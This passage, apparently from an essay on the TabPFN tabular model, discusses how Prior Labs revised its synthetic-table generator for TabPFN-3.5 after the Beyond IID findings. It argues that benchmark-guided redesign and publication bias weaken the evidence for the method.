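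Hollmann and colleagues see the generator as a way to program the network by example. If the network handles missing values badly, the designer adds tables with missing values and trains it again. Their company, Prior Labs, built TabPFN-3.5 to address the weaknesses that *Beyond IID* found, and its better results on grouped tables suggest that this approach can work. But Prior Labs also changed the network's input encoding and doubled the width of its main part, and the TabPFN-3.5 report does not separate the effects of these changes from that of the new tables.

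This kind of repair also requires someone to notice the failure first. Once the designers have used a benchmark to guide changes to the generator, it has influenced their choice of prior, so a better score on it is weaker evidence about other tables. Applications that nobody used in the design would be a better test. Prior Labs lists 98 published uses in health care and the life sciences in *TabPFN-3* (2026), but researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure, so the list does not show how often the method fails.
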